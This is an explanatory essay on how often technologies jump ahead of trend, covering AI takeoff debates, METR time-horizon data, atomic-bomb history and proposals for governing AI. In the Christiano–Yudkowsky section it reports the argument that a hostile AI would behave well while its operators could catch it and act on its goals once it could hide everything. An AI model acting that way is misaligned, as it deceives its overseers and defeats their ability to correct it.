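The researchers started with inventions that they or others suspected had caused a leap, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For each invention, they chose a measure (for the gin, pounds of cotton ginned per person per day), collected its past values, and calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each jump equaled.

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now stands at 800, it has gained 200 units in five years. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so the measure is 95 years ahead of trend.

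A jump 10 to 100 years ahead of trend counts as moderate, and one at least 100 years ahead counts as large. The researchers call a jump robust if they judge that the earlier trend was clear enough to rule out any plausible continuation reaching the new value. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each seem to have been over a thousand years ahead of trend, but those jumps are not robust because records of other early gins may be missing.

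Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events that caused large and robust jumps.

| Year | Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
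| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Power of an explosive for its weight | About 7,000 |
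| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

The size of a jump depends on how one extends the earlier trend. Engineers compare explosives by relative effectiveness, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of the explosive. By Grace's figures, this measure rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and then to about 4,500 with the first nuclear weapons.

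If effectiveness grew by a constant percentage, a fourfold rise in 1,000 years means it doubled every 500 years. At that rate, going from 2 to 4,500 would take just over 11 doublings, or about 5,600 years. If it grew by a constant amount, 1.5 points every 1,000 years, the same rise would take three million years. The table's figure of 7,000 years is much closer to the constant-percentage result, but under either assumption the jump equals more than 5,000 years of progress.

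The *Great Eastern* is a less clear case. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the largest British warships, which the researchers used to estimate the trend, had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola. Like the 1960 population curve, this one reached infinity at a fixed date, in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve, but even a much larger ship would have been only slightly further ahead, because the curve reached infinity about that many years later. Shipbuilders did not keep up with the curve, and Grace thinks they took about forty years to build anything larger than the *Great Eastern*.

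### Steady progress that crosses a threshold

A record can jump even when every technology involved is improving steadily. Until 1919, ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' 1903 airplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed for an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships.

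Flying across the Atlantic required a range of about 1,600 miles, and the first planes flew a few hundred feet. Designers made planes that flew faster and farther over the next sixteen years, but none of the extra speed affected the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in 1919. They averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so the record reflected all the progress since 1903 after a single flight.

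The 1957 missile jumped ahead of the trend in transatlantic speed for a similar reason. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. The fastest plane in the record in 1945 flew at 288 knots. No one could have predicted the jump from the Atlantic record alone, but Grace points out that someone who had watched rockets gaining speed faster than planes could have.

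AI may have thresholds of this kind too, and reliability is a likely one. Suppose a project has 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish fewer than one project in a hundred. At 99% it will finish about 37, and at 99.9% about 90. An employer who tried AI only on whole projects would see it become useful quite suddenly, but a researcher who tracked the error rate per step would have had warning.

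### How common large jumps are

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of such a jump in a given year, and these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress.

The yearly rate and the share of progress can lead to very different forecasts for AI. At 0.1% a year, the chance of a large robust jump in a given decade is about 1%. But this average includes long periods of little progress, and AI is progressing quickly. The share of progress is the better measure for estimating whether a jump will take AI to human level, assuming it gets there, and it suggests a chance of about one in seven.

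These figures are probably too high for a typical technology, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts therefore treats 32% as at best an upper bound. A smaller bias lowers the figures, because the data for some trends cover only a short period and may leave out jumps.

The totals also depend on how one counts. Ten events caused the 14 large robust jumps in the 12 trends, because one event can break several records. Grace gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another. Averaging the rates of the separate trends gives a yearly rate of 0.1%, while dividing all the jumps by all the years covered gives 0.02%. The second rate is lower because some trends go back thousands of years with very little data.

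The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by choosing 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been looking for jumps. After reading about each one, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the discontinuities, or 24% of the sample, looked large. Sempere guessed that a thorough study would confirm a third of these as large and robust, or 4 of the 50 technologies (8%).

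That is a quarter of the rate in the larger study, but it depends on one person's judgment and a guess about how many cases would hold up. Sempere also counted whole fields, such as aviation, each of which contains many trends. For AI, Sempere raised the chance to about 30% but admitted having no principled method for the adjustment. Together, the two studies suggest that a large, robust jump in AI is unlikely, but not unlikely enough to safely ignore when planning.

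Jumps were most common in features that were not a product's main purpose. The study's 16 product features, such as a ship's size or a gun's rate of fire, averaged 4.6 jumps of any kind each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 measures. The *Great Eastern*, a ship much larger than any before it, never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. None of the six measures closer to a product's purpose made a large jump. This may be because when many people are trying to improve something, one inventor seldom finds a century's worth of gains that the others missed.

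### The debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano made a similar argument about AI in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. Because companies are working hard to make AI useful, the slightly worse one should already have large effects. Christiano therefore expects a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

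Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) contains Yudkowsky's running commentary on the essay and a conversation between the two. Yudkowsky accepts that every invention has forerunners but denies that a forerunner that is almost as advanced has almost as large an effect. An hour before Fermi's pile became critical, it was almost critical but produced hardly any power. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo consisted mostly of known techniques, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played. Yudkowsky also asks where one could find an earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's market value. He returns most often to the evolution of humans from apes, but Christiano disputes its relevance to AI.

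Yudkowsky expects the economy to keep growing at an ordinary rate until an AI suddenly kills everyone. He thinks rules and habits will keep weaker AI from changing economic output much. For example, scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would not get vaccines to patients noticeably sooner.

He also thinks an AI with hostile goals would have a reason to wait. If it could hide only 95% of its actions, it would behave well to avoid being caught by its operators. Once it could hide everything, it would act on those goals. A small gain in ability would then cause a very large change in behavior, just as a little more range put planes far ahead of ships.

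The historical cases give some support to both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Measures close to a product's purpose rarely made large jumps, as Christiano's argument suggests. But a plane that could fly halfway across the Atlantic was not half as useful for crossing it as one that could fly all the way, which is the kind of case Yudkowsky has in mind. They disagree about whether the most important uses of AI have a similar threshold.

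Even a very rapid acceleration can pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. Suppose the world's growth rate doubled every year, from about 3% to 6%, 12%, 24%, 48%, 96% and beyond. Output would more than double over the four years in which growth rose from 6% to 48%, before any single year in which output doubled, so the takeoff would count as slow. If growth went from 3% one year to 30% the next and then to 300%, the takeoff would count as fast.

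The test is also hard to apply to Yudkowsky's scenario, because nobody would be left to check the result. He says he is happy to argue that no four-year doubling of output will come first, provided that an AI consuming the solar system within days counts as a doubling.

Christiano now estimates that, if developers do not slow down, there is a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). It would arrive before any four-year doubling of output, so whether the takeoff was slow by his own test would depend on how quickly the AI changed the economy. He wants the laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft.

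The AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil are somewhat closer to each other. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance, and Erdil about 20%, to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo was a main author of the AI Impacts study. He can know how rare large jumps are and still consistently expect an explosion, because a feedback loop can make progress extremely fast without a jump at any single point.

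### A jump or a faster rate

A technology can move ahead of trend in a single jump, or it can progress at a faster rate and get further ahead every year. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes measuring takeoff by the rate. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the pace of the past two decades, fields such as batteries and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI did all their scientists' intellectual work.

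Suppose one technology jumps ahead by nine years and then returns to its old pace, while another makes ten years of progress every year. After one year, both have made ten years of progress. After five years, the first has made 14 and the second has made 50.

Jumps and faster rates of progress usually came together. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change of pace coincided with a jump. Before the 1987 discovery, the record temperature for superconductors was rising by 0.41 degrees Celsius a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. She calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

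### AI's record so far

Neither of the two AI trends in the AI Impacts study had a jump of more than ten years. Chess programs improved steadily from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of a trend only two years long.

AI can overtake people quickly even when its progress is steady. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that within a year AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professional Go players to never losing one against the strongest. This could happen without a jump if the gap between weak and strong professionals is small compared with a year of AI progress.

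The best-known measure of more general ability is METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (2026) reports that the horizon grew smoothly from 2019 to 2025, doubling about every 196 days.

The trend has since become steeper. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) estimated a doubling time of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs might cause a leap, but he saw no very large jumps. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November 2026. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

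At the old pace, going from one hour to 27 hours would have taken about two and a half years, until the autumn of 2027. AI is nearly a year ahead of that trend, though this is a rough estimate because the tasks changed. The lead built up over many successive models, so it comes mostly from a faster rate of progress.

A jump of one year is tiny by the standards of the historical study, but those standards suit slower technologies. For the time horizon to jump ten years ahead of trend, it would need to double almost 19 times, which is a 400,000-fold increase. The next model after one with a one-hour horizon would have to be able to do a task that takes a person 200 working years. The lack of even a "moderate" jump so far is not very reassuring, because AI could change the world without making one.

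The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though each is a tenfold increase.

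METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

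Other measures show both a jump and a faster rate of improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves fit four measures of AI ability. On three of them, the best fit was one straight line for older models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. These three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at a task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

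### How far ahead Mythos was

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new model Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which tested whether a model could exploit a known flaw in software. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

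Epoch AI found that OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol was also well above the earlier trend, which makes it less likely that the earlier jump was a fluke. The UK government's AI Security Institute likewise called Mythos Preview a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly.

It is still unclear whether Mythos was a one-time jump or part of the doubled pace of progress that METR found at Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that a single jump at Mythos could explain the scores of public models, but that this explanation fails once METR's data on unreleased models are included.

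A third possibility is that progress jumped and then sped up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI redraw METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data quite well. The graph has too few models, and its error bars are too wide, to show which explanation is right.

Even if the faster rate is real, it may not keep increasing. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could hold progress back.

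### Jumps in ability and jumps in effects

A technology can make a great leap in ability and have little immediate effect. The Atlantic cable of 1858 was 2,085 years ahead of trend, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. A ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Penicillin, by contrast, caused no jump in the statistics on American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling quickly, even though most people think of it as a breakthrough.

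The effects of Mythos are also harder to measure than its ability. Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from more searching. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined.

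AI's usefulness in everyday work also seems to lag behind its test scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, while the figure from real work at OpenAI was about 12 minutes. Naam also found that the OpenAI figure had grown much more slowly since June than the extrapolation predicted. This comparison is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do any 27-hour job.

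Sudden effects can follow slow growth in everyday usefulness. Wiblin argues in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that straight lines on graphs are compatible with huge jumps in practical impact, and that society should base its response on what a model can do rather than on how far it exceeds the previous one. A bank with an undiscovered flaw in its software is equally exposed whether the first AI able to find it arrives seven months early or on trend, though an early arrival leaves the bank less time to fix the flaw.

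## The atomic bomb: what scientists foresaw and what governments controlled

The atomic bomb was the biggest leap ahead of trend in the AI Impacts study, yet one physicist thought of such a weapon almost twelve years before the first test. People also often draw on nuclear history when proposing ways to govern AI, because governments recognized the danger early and tried to bring the technology under international control.

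### From "moonshine" to the first test

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, said in a lecture that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany for London, read about the lecture in a newspaper. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that Szilard was then waiting at a traffic light when he realized that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction. He understood what this would mean for war partly because he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which countries fight with atomic weapons.

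Szilard did not know which element could sustain a chain reaction. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's team in Rome split uranium atoms but thought they had made new, heavier elements, and Fermi won a Nobel Prize partly for this mistake. The chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that the atoms were splitting. Until then, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction. After the news spread, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all independently thought of the chain reaction within about a week.

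The first test came in July 1945, six and a half years after Hahn's discovery. The US government spent $15 million in the first half of that period and $1.8 billion in the second. Several of the forecasts below are about uranium-235, a form that splits easily and makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. The outcomes use Ord's figures.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | Rutherford | No useful power from atoms | First reactor in 1942 |
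| 1934 | Szilard | A chain reaction is possible and could make a bomb | Correct |
| 1939 | Francis Perrin | A chain reaction needs at least 13 tons of uranium | The Hiroshima bomb used 64 kg |
| 1939 | Niels Bohr | A bomb would turn the US into "one huge factory" | 0.4% of US GDP at the peak |
| 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls | A pound or two of uranium-235 is enough | About 51 kg used, over twice the minimum |
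| 1941 | Britain's MAUD committee | A 3.6-kiloton explosion, from a plant costing $20 million | About 13 kilotons, from plants costing over $800 million |

Estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb fell more than 10,000-fold in nine months, partly because Frisch and Peierls were the first to consider nearly pure uranium-235. The British committee estimated the size of the explosion to within a factor of four but underestimated the cost of the plant by a factor of more than forty. Szilard was right that a bomb was possible, but nobody in 1934 could have said when it would come, because the date depended on the discovery of fission, which physicists and chemists kept missing.

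In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) argue that if the US had spent 40% of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody could have listed the problems to solve. By 1942 physicists had such a list, and more funding could speed up the work. Levin and Maas call the corresponding stage for AGI a "runway". They warn that governments might quite suddenly lose interest in cooperation once they believed AI had reached this stage.

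In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AGI had not yet become an engineering problem, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. Companies now spend far more than that. They may be doing so because they have a roadmap to AGI, but they also have paying customers to serve, so the spending does not show that AGI has become an engineering problem. Levin and Maas also allow that there may be no runway at all, if AGI depends on one last cheap discovery.

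### How well secrecy worked

Szilard patented the chain reaction in 1934 and gave the patent to the British Admiralty in 1936. Katja Grace later studied his efforts as a possible precedent for early work on AI risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's findings, says it is unclear whether Szilard meant the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military, and concludes that the patent did neither.

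After the discovery of fission, Szilard tried to stop other physicists from publishing. Fermi thought being conservative meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions. Ord notes the same misunderstanding at a 2015 conference on AI, where researchers thought it was conservative to assume that progress would be slow and safety experts thought it was conservative to assume that it would be fast.

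In March 1939 Fermi accepted a majority decision not to publish, but Joliot-Curie rejected it. In April his team published a measurement showing that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a military project followed immediately.

Szilard had more success with graphite, which slows neutrons and so helps a reactor work. He persuaded Fermi not to publish his graphite measurements. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and relied instead on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Soviet physicists had published accurate figures for graphite in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently never noticed, so they might have missed Fermi's paper too. Szilard also got a colleague to hold back a paper on what is now called plutonium. German physicists had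 the same idea two months later, while the Soviets learned of it only in 1943, from spies.

MIRI concludes that Szilard's push for secrecy probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons. Secrecy was less effective against the Soviet Union. Soviet spies collected about 10,000 pages on the bomb, and historians often estimate that this saved their country one or two years. Soviet scientists also guessed that the Americans were building a bomb when well-known physicists stopped publishing in journals.

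Ord infers that an AI developer's main ideas would leak within about two months to two years, even with wartime security. A company that planned to build powerful AI before its rivals and leave the safety work until just before it finished could therefore lose its lead before doing that work.

Secrecy also kept the Americans racing Germany after Germany had given up its bomb project in 1942. Many scientists had joined the American project because they feared a German bomb, and they didn't know that Germany had stopped. Einstein, who had signed a letter to President Roosevelt urging action, later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that without the American project the bomb would have come several years later, probably in several countries at once. The essay predicts that a pause in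 AI would have a similar effect, though the extra years could still have had some value.

### Could a test ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist on the American project, pointed out that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth. He wondered whether the heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse:

¹⁴N + ¹⁴N → ²⁴Mg + ⁴He + 17.7 MeV

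Each fusion releases energy, which could heat the surrounding air and cause more fusions until the whole atmosphere had burned. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled thinking it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk.

As with the multiplication factor in a reactor, the question was whether the process could sustain itself. Fusion would have to release energy faster than the hot air lost it, mostly as radiation. The group's calculations showed that it could not, and that the danger had appeared only because Teller's first assumptions were so pessimistic. In a later interview quoted in *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, Hans Bethe, who helped with the calculations, said he had not thought about the problem while watching the first test and agreed that he had been completely certain.

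Ord is less comfortable with how the decision was made. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and the scientists had a strong reason to want a reassuring answer. He suggests that a second team should have worked on the ignition problem independently, and that another should have looked for the best arguments against going ahead. In 1954 American physicists made a serious error in a similar calculation when they predicted that the Castle Bravo test would release five megatons. It released three times as much, because a form of lithium they had assumed to be inert took part in the reaction. The error shows that experts can leave out a reaction even when they know the laws of physics. It does not show that the earlier conclusion about ignition was unreliable, since a threefold mistake matters only if the margin of safety is smaller than that.

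The programmer Maciej Ceglowski opened *Superintelligence* (2016), a skeptical talk about AI, with this story. He said the physicists could trust their answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were "straightforward and fairly well understood". The case for a runaway intelligence explosion depends instead on a series of premises, for instance that an AI would want to improve itself and could do so at the speed of a computer. Ceglowski calls the upper limit of intelligence an empirical question we don't know how to answer.

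His contrast is an equally good reason to doubt anyone who is certain of catastrophe and anyone who is certain of safety. Teller's colleagues could show that the reaction would die out, but nobody can yet show this for AI's feedback loop, which researchers have barely begun to measure.

### The Baruch Plan

The scientists who foresaw the bomb had little say in how governments used it. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering detailed surrender terms, but an official who opposed the petition kept it from reaching him. In *Linkpost*, a review of a report on these failures, Langosco (2022) accepts a modest version of the report's lesson, that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they are dealing with.

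In 1944 Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and negotiate before an arms race began. Churchill rejected the idea. Ord believes that Bohr had won Roosevelt over, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) find in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that he mainly made Roosevelt suspect him of being a security risk.

Within two years, though, the US government was proposing something more radical. In March 1946, a group of experts that included Oppenheimer drew up a plan for a United Nations authority that would own the world's fissionable material and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. They thought inspections alone would not be enough. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that none would have a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

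Bernard Baruch, a financier and Truman's appointed negotiator, presented a tougher version that June. He told the delegates they were choosing "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, with no veto for any country. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its resources at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed destroying all bombs first, within three months, and keeping the veto. In December, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended it.

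Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan would have failed even with better diplomacy. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb, and Stalin had already committed to building a Soviet weapon. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. A joke in Washington held that the Russians couldn't deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949.

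Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which critics at the time considered irrelevant. If a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not the violator had a veto. It was harder to agree on the order of the steps, and an agreement on AI would face the same problem. A country that is ahead will want to inspect its rival's data centers before it slows down, and the rival will want it to slow down before allowing inspections.

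### What later treaties relied on

Governments had more success with narrower agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear sites. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The SALT agreements of the 1970s limited American and Soviet missiles, and ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* credits them with preparing the way for later cuts, though they did little to reduce existing arsenals.

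Separating uranium-235 took enormous plants, which gave inspectors something to look for. The site that housed them at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, accounted for about 60% of the cost of the wartime project. Missiles and nuclear tests are also hard to hide. The closest counterpart in AI is advanced chips, which come from a small number of suppliers. The table draws on the differences that Zaidi and Dafoe list and on Sophia Hatz's review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

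| What helped nuclear treaties | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| Bombs need scarce, highly processed material | Training the largest models takes many advanced chips |
| Inspectors can detect radioactive material | Data centers are large, but chips emit no radiation |
| Every new bomb needs more material | Anyone who obtains a trained model's files can copy them |
| Governments controlled the technology | Private companies do most of the work |
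| More bombs add little once a country can retaliate after any attack | More capable AI has no obvious point of "enough" |

The most serious difference between AI and the bomb is that an AI model can be copied. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium, but a stolen model is ready to run. Even the uranium bottleneck weakened after the war, when small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States developed centrifuges that separated uranium about fifty times as efficiently as the wartime methods. Better algorithms could similarly reduce the number of chips needed for dangerous AI, so any limit on chips would have to tighten as algorithms improved.

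Hatz examined 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of the bomb, strategy between rival states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Many discuss an AI equivalent of an atomic energy agency, but most of those stress that the model fits badly. Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ. Scholars borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn which policies would probably fail for AI, and take bold proposals more seriously because governments once considered similar ones.

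This seems right, but the sample was bound to favor the analogy. Hatz included only studies that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so critics who think the comparison is a waste of time were unlikely to appear. To learn from a difference, we also need to know that it matters. Chips aren't radioactive, which is important for inspections but doesn't help us predict whether two rivals will trust each other.

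### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies the idea of nuclear deterrence to AI. During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither had a good reason to attack. This was called mutual assured destruction. The paper proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a country that tries to build superintelligence can expect its rivals to stop it. Its rivals could begin with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centers.

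Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals already have this power over each other and want to make the arrangement more stable. Countries could put data centers far from cities, agree on which projects are acceptable and allow inspections. Countries would also keep chips and powerful models away from terrorists.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, takes the proposal seriously but doubts that it describes the present. Deterrence works only if each side believes that superintelligence is near, that its rival believes this too, and that the rival would risk a war to prevent it. It is also much harder to tell when a country is about to build superintelligence than when it has tested a bomb. Sabotage might delay a project by only a few months, and it could become harder as AI does more of the work and checks it for errors. A missile attack on data centers could start the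 war that everyone wanted to avoid.

The proposal also differs from nuclear deterrence in requiring a country to strike first, against something that does not exist yet. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. The closer precedent is the American debate of 1945 to 1949 about bombing the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons. Several generals favored it, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening war. The United States did not attack, which Zaidi and Dafoe attribute partly to a public tired of war, a shortage of bombs and poor information about where the Soviet sites were. Today's large data centers are easier to find, but North Korea built its bomb more recently, correctly betting that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

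In September 2026 the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

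US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That November, Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Even a written agreement would be difficult to enforce, because an inspector can count missiles but cannot easily tell whether an officer thought about an AI's recommendation or simply approved it.

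## An asteroid on course for Earth

A large asteroid would threaten rival countries alike, and none of them would gain by letting it hit. People who think the world is responding too slowly to advanced AI therefore like to compare it to an asteroid. They argue that governments would start work at once if astronomers announced that an asteroid was going to hit, and that governments should do the same about superintelligence.

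### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* quotes him as saying that this might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, Ng later added that we haven't even landed on Mars yet.

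In 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He asked readers to imagine an asteroid that will hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution, because nobody can say in advance how long the work will take.

Russell argues that when to start depends on how long preparation takes as well as when the problem arrives. If preparation takes 20 years, work on the asteroid has to begin by 2049. For AI, the arrival date is also uncertain, which is a reason to start earlier. Someone who trusted the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert date for AGI, 2050, and allowed 20 years would start in 2030. If AGI comes this century, that person would have about a 50% chance of starting too late.

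Russell assumes that the asteroid will hit, so the example does not show that a dangerous AI is coming. It also only partly answers Ng, who had said that the problem was far off and that he did not know how to work on it productively. Engineers know roughly what they would do about an asteroid, but nobody in 1932 could have planned an atomic bomb. Early work on AI safety could be wasted if nobody builds the systems it concerns.

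Ng thought computers might need hundreds of years to become creative, but eleven years later they were solving famous open problems in mathematics. Russell also disagreed with Ng's Mars analogy, and suggested comparing AI to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat. In this analogy, unlike the asteroid one, people cause the problem themselves.

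### Why an early push is easier

With an asteroid, there is a physical reason to start early. A small push along its orbit changes how long it takes to go around the Sun, so it gets further from its old schedule every year. Its position shifts by roughly

3 × change in speed × time since the push

Turning a direct hit into a miss requires shifting the asteroid by at least the Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometers. A push given 50 years before impact has to change the asteroid's speed by only 1.4 millimeters per second. A push given one year before impact has to change it by 50 times as much, about 7 centimeters per second.

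On September 26, 2022, NASA tested such a push by crashing its 580-kilogram DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a 151-meter-wide asteroid that orbits a larger one and posed no threat to Earth. To count as a success, the test had to change the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit by at least 73 seconds. NASA (2022) reported that the orbit had shortened by 32 minutes, give or take two minutes, from 11 hours and 55 minutes to 11 hours and 23 minutes. The recoil from rock blasted off the surface had added to the spacecraft's push.

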